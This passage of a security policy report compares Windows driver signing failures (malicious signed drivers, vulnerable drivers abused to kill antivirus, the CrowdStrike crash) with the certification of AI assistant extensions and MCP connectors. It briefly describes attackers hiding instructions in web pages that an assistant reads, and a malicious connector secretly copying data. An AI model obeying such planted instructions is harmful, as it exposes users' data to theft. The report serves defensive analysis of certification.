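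The list of exceptions covers widely used cross-signed drivers that Microsoft considers reputable, and in some cases entire publishers. Microsoft chose them with the help of two years of data on billions of driver loads. As a result, a popular old driver can keep loading without ever passing the compatibility tests, while an equally sound driver for a rare machine may be blocked.

If Windows blocks a driver, the user can look for a newer version or ask the manufacturer to have the driver certified. Microsoft offers no way to exempt a single driver. Users can turn off the whole policy, but they have to restart the computer and change its firmware settings by hand. Microsoft designed it this way so that malicious software couldn't turn the policy off secretly. One contributor to *Advancing Windows driver security + The Windows Driver Policy*, another thread on the developers' forum, called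 the change a nightmare for old devices that run without problems and predicted that it would drive more small companies out of the Windows market.

### An override for an organisation's own drivers

Some organisations can't or won't send their drivers to Microsoft. A defence contractor's driver might be secret, and a factory might have written one for a machine that nobody else owns. Such organisations can now approve their own drivers through App Control for Business, a Windows feature that controls which software may run. They write a policy listing the certificates or individual files they trust, and the kernel checks each driver against that list.

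Microsoft made this difficult on purpose. The organisation must sign the policy with a key that the computer's Secure Boot settings recognise, and only someone who controls those settings can add such a key. It must then reset or reinstall Windows, and remove Microsoft's default driver policy if it is already active. If someone later deletes the signed policy without a valid replacement, Windows won't start. The Home edition doesn't offer the feature.

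These obstacles make it hard for an attacker to persuade an ordinary user to trust a harmful driver.

### What happens to attestation signing

The developers on the forum noticed that the 2026 announcement didn't say whether attestation-signed drivers would still load under the new policy. In its guide to the policy, Microsoft asks for drivers "properly signed" through the compatibility programme's certification process, which could exclude attestation-signed ones. But on other pages, Microsoft treats attestation as part of the same programme and still says that Windows trusts the signature.

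A later notice suggests that attestation signing will survive. From March 2027, Microsoft will require a list of software components with each driver submitted for recent versions of Windows, and a statement on whether any known vulnerability affects the driver. According to *Windows 11 driver signing will require SBOMs and VEX statements*, a forum page that reproduces the notice, the rule covers both fully certified and attestation-signed drivers. Microsoft would have little reason to write rules for signatures that Windows was about to reject.

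Microsoft attributes the new requirement to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Microsoft, a private certifier, will therefore refuse to sign a driver if any of the paperwork required by that law is missing or invalid.

### From bugs to identity to malice

Microsoft's stated reasons for signing changed along with the rules. The WHQL tests were meant to find bugs. In its first known explanation of the Windows 10 rules (quoted by Chappell), Microsoft wrote that they would reduce the risk from lost or stolen signing keys and ensure that it had "strongly authenticated" publishers. By July 2016 a Microsoft writer was telling users that the rules limited the risk from "malicious driver software" (quoted in WinBuzzer, 2016). Microsoft's current guide gives malware, instability and security flaws as reasons for the policy.

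Each purpose needs different evidence. Test results are useful for finding bugs, because an honest company wants to find them too. They are much less useful against malice, because a malicious company could submit a driver that passes every compatibility test. An identity check makes a company easier to trace after an attack, which deters businesses with a reputation to protect, but it doesn't show what a driver does. A malware scan looks for harmful code directly, though it works best on known attacks.

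Microsoft receives the finished driver file on both routes but doesn't ask for the source code, so a reviewer would find it much harder to spot a well-hidden malicious function. Attestation signing shows how far the purpose of certification has moved, because the company submitting the driver still has to prove who it is but can skip the tests that were once the only way to get Microsoft's signature.

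## How certified drivers still caused harm

Ransomware gangs often use Windows drivers with valid signatures to switch off antivirus software before they lock a victim's files. Microsoft signed some of these drivers itself without realising they were malicious. Others come from honest companies but contain a flaw that a gang can exploit. A driver can also do great damage without any attacker, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

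### What an attacker gains from a driver

In the attacks that Microsoft has described, the intruder already had administrator rights, or had talked the user into running an installer, before the driver loaded. He still wants the driver because administrator rights no longer give full control of Windows. *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026) explains that since version 8.1 Windows has run some programs, including Microsoft's antivirus Defender, as protected processes that even an administrator can't stop. Code in the kernel can stop them, so an intruder with a suitable driver can shut down the software that would have reported the attack, which gives him more time.

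### Malicious drivers that Microsoft signed

Trend Micro's timeline of abuses of the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program begins in June 2021 with a driver called Netfilter. According to Microsoft, an account holder had submitted drivers to the programme that a third party had built. The drivers let players in China fake their location in online games, and could help cheats take over other players' accounts by recording what those players typed. The programme itself had signed the malicious files, and nobody had stolen Microsoft's signing key.

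Microsoft suspended the account, reviewed the account's other submissions, and updated Defender to detect the drivers. It also published the hashes of 74 malicious files so that other antivirus companies could block them, and promised to refine its checks on partners. It didn't say how long players had been using the drivers. Four months later, the security firm Bitdefender disclosed FiveSys, another driver certified under the same programme, which stole gamers' passwords and hijacked their purchases.

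In the next known case, described in SentinelOne's *Driving Through Defenses* (2022), intruders at telecommunications, outsourcing and financial companies used Poortry, a driver that shuts down security software. Several developer accounts had obtained Microsoft signatures for malicious drivers, and Microsoft (2022) thought intruders had probably used the drivers to help deploy ransomware.

Microsoft received another malicious submission on 29 September 2022 and suspended the accounts in early October. The drivers it had already signed still worked, and on 19 October three security firms reported attacks that used them. Eight weeks later, on 13 December, Microsoft announced that it had revoked the certificate for the files. Suspending an account stops new approvals, but someone still has to find and withdraw the earlier ones.

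Poortry's makers had used attestation signing, which does not require test results, according to Andreas Klopsch, a researcher at the security firm Sophos. After Microsoft closed that route to them, they kept developing the driver by other means. ThaiCERT's *New Osiris Ransomware Variant Discovered, Uses BYOVD Technique to Disable Security Tools* (2026) reports that attackers used Poortry against a large food franchise operator in Southeast Asia in November 2025, three years after Microsoft suspended the original accounts.

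Microsoft had to deal with malicious signed drivers again in 2023. Sophos reported more of them on 9 February, and Microsoft added detections on 2 March but did not publish its advisory until July (Microsoft, 2023). Customers needed an offline scan to find any malicious driver they had installed before March. Before the advisory came out, the security expert Kevin Beaumont posted three more examples of signed malware. In *Attackers Continue to Leverage Signed Microsoft Drivers* (Goldman, 2023), a manager at the security firm Mandiant said it was unclear how much Microsoft could do without better detection of malicious files when they are submitted.

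In May and June 2026, according to Symantec's *GodDamn Ransomware*, intruders used a driver called PoisonX to disable an unnamed company's defences and launched ransomware five days after their first visible activity. Symantec believes that PoisonX is malicious by design and that its developers got Microsoft to sign it, but doesn't explain how they did so. Microsoft's April 2026 policy targets older, cross-signed drivers, so it was not designed to catch a driver like this one.

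Microsoft's scans miss such drivers partly because legitimate security tools also need to stop other programs. One driver that Monzani and colleagues studied seemed designed to end protected processes, but they had too little context to call it malicious. A reviewer with only the file and the company's description would often have even less information.

### False and stolen identities

The security firm Group-IB collected evidence on more than 620 malicious signed drivers from 2020 to early 2025. Attackers used more than 80 certificates and more than 60 accounts in the compatibility programme to get them signed. Since 2020, the programme has been a more common route for criminals than cross-signing. Group-IB can count only drivers that somebody discovered, and it counts slightly different versions of one driver separately. It also doesn't estimate how many drivers Microsoft signed in total,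 so we can't calculate a failure rate.

Thieves had stolen some of the certificates from well-known companies. Others belonged to companies founded after 2019 that had left almost no public trace. One of these companies began signing malicious drivers within two months of its founding.

Every applicant to Microsoft's programme needs an Extended Validation certificate, which should have made it hard for criminals to get in. The certificate authority checks the applicant's entry in a government register, address, phone number, web domain and the authority of the person who applies. It also expects the company to have operated for at least three years, but accepts a letter from a bank, lawyer or accountant in place of that history. It does most of the other checks on paper, with a phone call as the main human contact. Group-IB cites one criminal group that registered fake companies in the United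 States and Britain and sold the resulting certificates for between $260 and $15,000 each. In 2025, Group-IB found at least ten sellers on underground markets. It recommends that certificate authorities meet applicants in person.

The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in June 2010, signed its drivers with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Stricter paperwork wouldn't have stopped them, because the certificates belonged to real companies. The Realtek signature dated from January 2010, and the issuing authority revoked the certificate in July, so the attackers could use it for about six months.

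Attackers can also target certificate authorities. In April 2026, someone stole codes from DigiCert, a large one, and used them to get 60 code-signing certificates, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026). Some of those certificates were used to sign malware. iTnews mentions a remote-access program, not a driver, but DigiCert also issues the certificates that driver companies need.

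### Signatures backdated to before 2015

In 2016 Microsoft let Windows keep accepting drivers whose signing certificates were issued before 29 July 2015. The security check therefore depended on a date, which attackers learned to falsify.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, reported in July 2023 that attackers were signing new drivers with old certificates and backdating the signatures. It had seen thousands of malicious drivers made this way, none of which Microsoft had examined. Software for doing this had been online since 2018, and Talos found more than a dozen old certificates with their keys on a public code-sharing site, some of them stolen years earlier. *Malicious Microsoft Drivers Could Number in the Thousands* (Goldman, 2023) reports that RedDriver, one of the drivers that used the exception, took control of victims' web browsing and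 had been active since at least 2021.

Microsoft blocked every certificate that Talos had identified but kept the exception, so attackers could still use any other old certificate whose key had leaked. The exception lasted almost ten years, until the April 2026 policy began to remove trust in cross-signed drivers.

### Honest drivers that attackers bring along

An attacker can use a flawed driver that someone else made instead of making his own. Suppose a security company writes a driver that can stop any program, but forgets to make it check who is sending it commands. The company releases a corrected version, but the old file still carries a valid signature. An attacker can copy the old file onto a victim's computer, load it, and use it to stop the antivirus software, even if the victim never bought the company's product. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver",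 or BYOVD.

Check Point Research's *Silent Killers* (2025) uncovered a campaign in which attackers, from June 2024, used an old driver called Truesight to shut down programs on a list of 192 names, most of them security software. The driver was part of a tool for removing hidden malware. Version 3.4.0 had fixed the flaw that allowed this, and Microsoft was already blocking several flawed versions. The attackers chose version 2.0.2, which Microsoft's rule had missed and which Windows 11 still loaded under its exception for old certificates.

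The rule specified the file, a range of versions and the certificates that had signed them. Version 2.0.2 fell inside that range, so the rule probably missed it because its certificate wasn't listed. The attackers also produced more than 2,500 variants of the file with different hashes but the same valid signature. This was possible because a Windows signature doesn't cover every byte of a file. A list of known hashes would not have blocked new variants. After Check Point reported the campaign, Microsoft issued a rule blocking all the variants on 17 December 2024, about six months after the first attack.

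Nobody knows how many such drivers exist. Monzani and colleagues ran 8,779 malware samples that loaded 773 different signed drivers, and recorded what each driver did inside the kernel. Their system flagged suspicious behaviour in 48 drivers that nobody had reported as vulnerable. They confirmed seven by hand and reported them to Microsoft. One was an old driver signed by Microsoft that malware was using to turn off the signature check. Vinopal (2024), in *Breaking boundaries*, searched more widely and found thousands of drivers that were potentially at risk, although most may turn out to be harmless.

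### The slow blocklist

Microsoft's main defence against flawed drivers is a blocklist of drivers that Windows refuses even if their signatures are valid. Microsoft says it introduced the list as an option in Windows 10 version 1809, released in 2018, and turned it on for everyone only with the 2022 update of Windows 11. Until October 2022, a fault prevented new entries from reaching computers that hadn't installed a full new release of Windows, so older versions had an out-of-date list.

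The list also falls behind by design. In its guidance as of December 2025, Microsoft said it typically updates the list once or twice a year, with each major release, though users can install newer versions themselves. Guardsix, a security company, says Microsoft now describes the updates as quarterly. The list Microsoft sends to ordinary computers is also shorter than the one it publishes online, because blocking a driver can break a device or, in rare cases, crash Windows. A business can install the full list at its own risk.

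Mondoo's *CVE-2022-50238* records this mismatch itself as a security weakness. Microsoft disputes that, explaining that most users need the compatible version. But *VA-25-273-01*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that the list does not "adequately block known-vulnerable drivers" and can leave users unsure which drivers Windows is blocking.

The delays have been longer for honest drivers than for malicious ones:

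| Driver | When the problem was known | When Microsoft acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious drivers reported in 2023 | 9 February 2023, report to Microsoft | 2 March 2023, detection in Defender | 3 weeks |
| Poortry and similar drivers | 19 October 2022, report to Microsoft | 13 December 2022, revocation announced | 8 weeks |
| Truesight 2.0.2, honest but flawed | June 2024, first known attacks | 17 December 2024, on the blocklist | 6 months |
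| A backup program's driver, honest but flawed | 2023, public advisory | April 2026, on the blocklist | More than 2 years |

Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the dates don't all mark the same event. For instance, attacks with Truesight began well before Microsoft heard of them. But the difference has an obvious explanation, since nobody complains when Microsoft blocks a malicious driver.

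Blocking a vulnerable driver can also disrupt products that depend on it. Macrium Reflect, a program that copies whole disks, had a driver with a flaw that the advisory rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. When Microsoft finally blocked the vulnerable versions in April 2026, several other companies' backup products could no longer open their own backups, iTnews reports. Microsoft didn't explain why it had waited so long.

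Microsoft also sometimes distributes flawed drivers. In November 2026, Windows Update was still sending computers an outdated Intel driver that could let a user gain extra privileges, according to the Russian CNews report *Windows заражает себя «дырявым» драйвером Intel прямо через «Центр обновления»* (2026).

### The CrowdStrike crash

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's security product Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though its kernel driver had passed Microsoft's certification tests. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

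Falcon's driver works partly by reading data files that describe suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sends out new files several times a day, so that it can respond to new attacks without releasing a new driver. CrowdStrike's root-cause report, published that August, explains how one of these files caused the crash:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields. The driver's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
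2. For months nothing went wrong, because every file told the driver to accept anything in the last field, so it never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July, a new file told the driver to compare the last field with something specific. The driver tried to read a 21st value, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's software for checking its data files also assumed that the driver supplied 21 values. The company then sent the file to all its online customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but crashed computers often crashed again when they restarted, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

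The mistake was already in the driver when Microsoft certified it, but the tests didn't trigger it because only a data file that didn't yet exist could do so. Microsoft couldn't have solved the problem by certifying every data file either, because its full tests take far longer than the few hours a security company may have to respond to a new attack.

CrowdStrike added the missing check to its driver, began releasing data files in stages, and let customers control when they receive them. By mid-2025, Microsoft was requiring its partner security companies to release their updates gradually and practise their response to incidents.

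Microsoft also wants security software to leave the kernel. In June 2025 it said it would give selected partners a preview the next month of a platform that lets their products run outside the kernel, where a crash wouldn't take down Windows. The announcement set no deadline for companies to move, and the change was far from complete at the start of 2026, when Monzani and colleagues still described modern security products as a combination of protected programs and kernel drivers. Moving the products out would make another crash like CrowdStrike's less likely, but it wouldn't protect them from a malicious driver such as PoisonX, which would still have more power than the programs it attacked.

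### What signing made harder

Despite these failures, Microsoft has good reason to restrict which drivers can load. Trend Micro's *The Evolution of Windows Kernel Threats*, which examined attacks from April 2015 to October 2022, concludes that newer Windows protections reduced the volume of malicious kernel software and helped investigators trace it to its creators. Attackers could no longer load unsigned code directly, so they had to abuse other people's drivers, misuse built-in tools or attack older systems. Talos considers compulsory signatures the most critical defence against malicious drivers, even though it reported thousands that had got around them.

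Microsoft says that its tests, scans and identity checks have "significantly reduced" attackers' ability to run malicious code in the kernel. It gives no figures, and it benefits if people believe the claim. It also hasn't published how many malicious submissions it rejects, which would be the most direct evidence that the checks work.

Criminals pay up to $15,000 for a certificate on the underground market, which is some indirect evidence that they need one to load a driver. A ransomware gang can afford that, but the price would discourage someone who only wanted to cheat at a game. Goldman reports that Sophos saw attackers moving from the certificates of little-known companies to more trusted signatures, which suggests that the cheaper certificates had become less useful.

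Signatures also make it easier to clean up after an attack. By Group-IB's figures, each certificate or account signed between four and five malicious drivers on average (620 divided by about 140), so withdrawing one can disable several drivers, including some that nobody has found yet. Signatures can also help investigators link attackers. Group-IB found apparently unrelated ransomware groups using the same signing accounts, which suggested that they shared suppliers.

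Researchers found more than 250 malicious signed drivers in 2022, the peak year, and fewer after that. Group-IB thinks the fall was probably caused by security companies reporting abused accounts. Some attackers may simply have switched to exploiting flawed drivers from honest companies. Monzani and colleagues say that getting Microsoft to sign a malicious driver is risky for malware authors, and that attackers often exploit legitimate drivers instead. The blog Hive Security cites a March 2026 count, without naming the researchers, of 54 attack tools that relied on only 35 legitimate drivers. If the count is right, 35 well-written blocking rules could stop all 54 tools, at least until their makers found other drivers.

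### Identity fraud and malicious submissions in AI directories

The three big AI directories don't appear to check publishers more strictly than certificate authorities check driver companies, so a criminal who can get an Extended Validation certificate through identity fraud could probably register as a publisher the same way.

A remote connector is easier to hijack than a driver. An attacker who steals a driver company's key today still has to send the malicious driver to Microsoft, but one who breaks into the notes company's server can change what `search` does for every customer without submitting anything. The connector's name and address in the directory would still be correct.

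Directories will also list malicious extensions by mistake. Microsoft signed Netfilter and Poortry even though it had the finished driver files, and a platform reviewing a remote connector has less to inspect. The platform is at a greater disadvantage after someone discovers an attack. Microsoft could recheck the Netfilter account's other submissions because it had received the files. OpenAI could reread the tool definitions it had stored, but it couldn't check what the notes company's server had done with customers' searches the previous month.

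A bad connector usually has less power than a bad driver, though. A malicious notes service can steal whatever its users store in it or let the model send to it, but it can't switch off their antivirus software. A local server can do more, because it runs with the user's own permissions.

### Old approvals and old versions

The AI directories are too new to have many exceptions for old listings, but they will face the same pressure to create them. In 2026, Anthropic twice changed its rules on who may apply. Whenever a platform tightens its rules, it has to decide whether existing listings must meet the new ones. If they are exempt, a criminal has a reason to buy an old listing instead of applying for a new one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar exception for products already on sale when its main rules take effect.

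Backdating should be less of a problem for plugin directories, because a directory keeps its own record of when it approved each listing. Driver makers could sign drivers on their own computers and falsify the date.

Flawed old versions of local extensions, like those of drivers, remain dangerous because anyone who has kept a copy can still run them. Truesight's maker could fix its driver but couldn't recall the old version. Remote connectors avoid this problem, because once the notes company repairs its server, the flawed version is gone for everybody.

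A flawed or easily misused AI extension is easier for an attacker to reach than a driver. The attacker needs administrator rights to install the driver, but the user has already installed the extension, so the attacker may only need to hide instructions in a web page that the assistant reads. Drivers have no equivalent of this attack, because Windows doesn't decide what to do based on text written by strangers.

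### Updates that nobody certified

The CrowdStrike crash is the closest parallel to a problem that every remote connector has. CrowdStrike's data files were a small part of a product whose main code had passed Microsoft's tests, but in the notes connector, all the code that handles customers' notes is outside the approval. Even OpenAI's continuous review wouldn't detect a change to that code.

CrowdStrike noticed its mistake quickly because millions of computers crashed, but a server that secretly copies data gives no such visible sign. The malicious version of the email server `postmark-mcp` was available for eight days before the public warning, about 150 times as long as CrowdStrike's faulty file.

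Gradual release would help with honest mistakes. The notes company could give a new version of `archive_note` to 1% of customers first and wait a day for complaints. The company would have to do this voluntarily, because a platform that can't see a server's code can't tell how the company releases it.

### Who controls what loads

Nearly everything Microsoft did about bad drivers depended on its control of the Windows kernel. When it revokes a certificate or adds a driver to the blocklist, it can make Windows refuse the file, whoever supplied it. AI applications have no shared control like this. If OpenAI removed the notes connector from its directory, customers could still reach the same server through another company's assistant. Each application would have to learn of the problem and block the server itself.

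Even with a single point of control, Microsoft has taken months or years to block some flawed drivers because customers depended on them. An AI platform would face the same pressure over a popular connector, since blocking it would interrupt work at every office that used it.

Users can't turn off Microsoft's April 2026 driver policy without changing their computer's firmware settings. By contrast, a user can connect Claude to an MCP server that no one has reviewed by entering an address and accepting a warning. A company's administrator can forbid this, but a home user who adds a "free notes assistant" on a stranger's advice has no administrator to block it.

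## Who should certify AI extensions

No organisation controls AI extensions the way Microsoft controls Windows drivers, so it isn't obvious who should certify them. The certifier could be the platform, an independent laboratory, the operators of an open registry, a public authority, or the business that uses the extension. Some researchers think it matters more to limit what every extension can do, whoever made it.

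All of these candidates face the same practical problems. A certifier needs evidence, which for a remote server should include the code the publisher keeps. The people who pay for certification are often not the ones harmed by the certifier's mistakes. The certifier also has to withdraw approvals quickly and deal with tens of thousands of small publishers, many of whom give their work away.

### The platform

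The platforms already do most of the reviewing. In its plugin guidelines, OpenAI calls the ecosystem "built on trust", since users expect plugins to be safe and developers expect a fair process. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it reviews software for safety, security and compatibility, on submission and afterwards.

A platform can see an extension in real use, while a laboratory would have only a test account. Anthropic, for example, logs the inputs and answers of tool calls, including what Claude sends to the notes connector and what comes back. A platform can also block a tool in its own assistant for all users at once. But it can't see what the notes company does with a search after receiving it.

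The platform pays for most of this work, which helps small publishers, but it bears little of the loss if a review fails. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf, and publishers have to indemnify Anthropic against claims. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI holds outside developers responsible for the data their apps receive. If a platform approved a connector that stole users' notes, the platform might lose some customers, but the users would bear the harm from the theft.

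Platforms also want a large catalogue, so they have a reason to keep reviews light. OpenAI told developers in its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* that it was reducing repeat review work. For example, once OpenAI has approved an app to embed pages from other websites, later versions no longer go through a more sensitive review just because they use that feature. This may be sensible, since the repeat reviews may have found little, but outsiders have no figures to check.

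A platform may also compete with the publishers it reviews. Anthropic lists its own connectors in the same directory as everyone else's. OpenAI bars plugins from transferring money, while it said on a help page that it planned to support a standard for instant checkout inside ChatGPT. There are good safety reasons for the ban, but it also steers payments towards the route OpenAI chose.

The platform also decides who gets customers. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage, which favours those already popular, and allows rare exceptions to its directory terms for strategic partners.

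These conflicts affect some decisions more than others. A platform has a strong reason to remove a connector that steals passwords, because news of the theft would make users wary of the whole directory. It has much less reason to reject a popular connector that collects slightly more data than it needs. Platforms could let outsiders check for such bias by publishing how many submissions they reject and why.

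### A laboratory that the publisher pays

An independent laboratory has no incentive to approve extensions just to fill a directory. *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems* (2025) calls for cross-platform certification under a global standard that grades services on how well they resist attack, where their data comes from and how open their operations are. A laboratory could also read the notes company's server code under a confidentiality agreement, whereas the company might refuse to show that code to a platform that could become its competitor.

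*Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, explains the need for certificates with an example from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers won't pay more than the average of $1,500, so the owners of good cars stop selling and the price falls towards $1,000. A reliable inspection would let those owners prove their cars are good. But a certificate only works if it costs good sellers less to get than bad ones.

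*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether two website seals met this condition. Companies paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal, and BBBOnLine sold a similar one. Edelman examined about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for emails and installed downloads to see what each site did to its visitors.

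| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. The TRUSTe seal should have slightly lowered a visitor's confidence, because 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had it (50 of 13,198), compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183).

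The difference remained when Edelman accounted for popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two seals in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any of them required a member to change its practices.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed, that all the others had to make changes before they got the seal, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one site Edelman had named was on its customer list only because of a database error. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The exact figures may therefore be off, but SiteAdvisor being too strict with all websites wouldn't explain why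 those with the seal did worse.

TRUSTe's best defence is that its seal certified only that a site followed its own privacy policy. TRUSTe had no rule against bundling unwanted software with a download, so some of the 50 untrustworthy sites may have met all its criteria. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were mistaken, and users could make the same mistake about the word "Verified" beside a connector.

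*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports similar problems with payment equipment. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. A government body issues the certificate and can take away the licence of a laboratory that does poor work, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. Laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business.

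Under this system, the makers of the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers typed their PINs, could advertise that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. But a criminal could cut a small hole in the case, reach the wiring with a paperclip, and record PINs and card details. The recording device would fit in a compartment at the back of the terminal. The researchers couldn't get the evaluation report or find out which laboratory had written it. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government body had certified it. The British banks' trade association was careful to call such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference few shoppers would have understood.

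Banks used the IBM 4758 to protect cryptographic keys, and the device had the highest rating under a US government standard. The rating covered its hardware and core software but not the banking software that ran on it, which an attacker could exploit to extract the keys. Similarly, a SOC 2 report that leaves out the notes connector doesn't show whether the connector is secure.

Shoppers bore much of the loss. When they disputed payments, banks cited the certification as evidence that the system was secure, often without disclosing the reports. Anderson and Fuloria argue that a bank that can pass on the cost of fraud won't work hard enough to prevent it. They report that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards, although other causes may have contributed. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson (2020) concludes that such certifiers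 serve mainly as a "liability shield". Ross Anderson also co-wrote the other two papers, so the three aren't independent opinions. However, other people could have tested the attack themselves with a terminal and a paperclip.

### What has made paid certification work better

Certifiers do better when their mistakes lose them money. The US insurance industry set up Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894 because insurers were paying for fires. But Anderson notes that much of its income now comes from testing fees. He adds that laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, withdraw certificates as attacks improve, while American laboratories seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

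It also helps if the examiner is rewarded for finding faults. NASA paid contractors a bonus for every bug they found in its software for crewed space flight. Another approach is to rate companies without waiting for them to apply, so they can't avoid a bad rating by hiring a more lenient examiner. Bitsight scans the internet for companies' unpatched servers and other signs of security problems, and insurers use its ratings. But Bitsight would learn little about `archive_note` this way, because it looks at servers from the outside.

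Stricter checks seem to help too, but they are slow. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did, and its members had a better record. But that comparison depends on only three untrustworthy sites and isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's figures for BBBOnLine show the opposite, though that result isn't significant either. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman studied it, and it later closed to new applicants.

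Reformers of the Common Criteria had less success. From 2015 they introduced shared criteria for each type of product, which companies developed with governments and academics. Anderson says that outside Europe, sellers captured the process and used it for marketing.

Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers perhaps shouldn't be free to choose the laboratory or the level of certification when other people have to rely on the result. For AI extensions, a platform could keep a panel of laboratories, assign one to each applicant at random, and publish the reports. The notes company would still pay, but it couldn't reward a laboratory for being lenient.

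Price limits how many publishers a laboratory can serve. According to Anderson, a start-up that wants to sell a device like the IBM 4758 may spend several million euros and several years on certification. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme charges £300 to validate a company's own answers about basic security. At that price, covering the 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry in August would cost about £7.2 million, but nobody would have looked at their code. Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a simple burglar alarm. Spending the same time on each server would take about 1,000 people a year.

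### A foundation or an open registry

An open registry can be neutral between platforms, but the maintainers of the official one, the MCP Registry, describe their moderation as "quite permissive" and tell users to assume that there is little or none. They remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Publishers have to prove that they control the name they use, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain, but the maintainers leave code scanning to others.

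*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes that registries take on a more ambitious role by supporting servers that outsiders can verify. A server's reputation would depend on security reviews, independent audits and incident reports as well as popularity.

Volunteers may not be enough to do those reviews. In a 2004 post on the Secure Coding mailing list, the founder of Sardonix, a website for community security audits, wrote that the silence from people willing to audit code had been "deafening". He estimated that a new form of evaluation he was developing would cost about $50,000 in labour. At that price, reviewing every server in the August registry would cost $1.2 billion. AI has since made reading code much cheaper, but people still have to confirm what it finds.

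A registry could make a bigger difference when an extension turns out to be harmful, because one entry may feed many directories. But users mostly deal with those directories, which keep their own copies of the registry's data. If the registry deleted a fake notes connector, the fake would stay in each directory until that directory updated its copy. A member of the team behind two of Microsoft's software marketplaces raised this problem in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. A shared list of withdrawn extensions would work faster if AI applications checked it before every connection.

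### A public authority

Maibaum and Wassyng, in *A Product-Focused Approach to Software Certification*, argue that self-regulation of critical products doesn't work and that overseeing bodies have to certify them. A public authority could demand to see the notes company's server code without needing the company's fees or goodwill. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives authorities such powers but leaves most manufacturers to assess their own products.

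Governments have tried certifying software directly. From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency evaluated computer systems against a standard known as the Orange Book, at taxpayers' expense. This removed the incentive to please the seller, but an evaluation could take two or three years, and Anderson says the approved products were always obsolete. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panellist on one of the Orange Book's ratings: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

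An authority without enough staff may end up checking documents instead of testing tools. Anderson reports that the US Food and Drug Administration puts about half a day of engineering effort into each medical device and doesn't get the device to test. At that rate, reviewing the August registry would take about 55 person-years, even without calling any of the tools.

Authorities can also delegate certification to the companies they oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's engineers do much of its safety evaluation before two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. As part of the fix, the agency resumed checking each plane itself after manufacture. Microsoft also took back control of driver signing after years of delegating identity checks to certificate authorities.

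Maibaum and Wassyng wrote about critical products, but most extensions aren't critical. An authority that tried to certify every note-taking skill would have little time left for connectors that handle medical records.

### The organisation that uses the extension

A bank that connects the notes service to its own agent knows what else the agent can reach, which none of the other candidates know. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) argues that an institution should scale its checks on outside software to the authority it gives that software. It predicts that institutions under close scrutiny will be the first to adopt approved catalogues, gateways, lists of permitted tools and ways to revoke access. Its evidence on MCP is a snapshot of a fast-changing field, but companies already sell such products. For example, Microsoft's gateway can add logins, usage limits and logs to MCP traffic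 without any change to the servers behind it.

A 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, by a task force under Willis Ware, already distinguished between certifying a design and certifying an installation. Murdoch and colleagues complain that people still treat certifying the installation as an afterthought. A platform that reviews the notes connector is certifying a design, but only the bank can certify the installation. The bank would have to check, for instance, that its agent can call `search` but not `archive_note`, and can't email strangers while it has customers' notes in its context.

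The bank has good reason to be careful because it bears much of the loss. It can also cut off a connector at its gateway within minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve each new tool before it joins the list of tools the agent may call. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) says organisations also need incident procedures, such as rules on whom to alert when they find a poisoned tool.

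Having customers check extensions themselves has drawbacks, though. The bank can't read the notes company's code unless their contract allows it, and a small customer would struggle to negotiate that permission. Customers also repeat each other's work. If 1,000 businesses each spent a day checking the notes connector, they would spend 1,000 days on work that one laboratory might do better in ten.

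### Limiting what any extension can do

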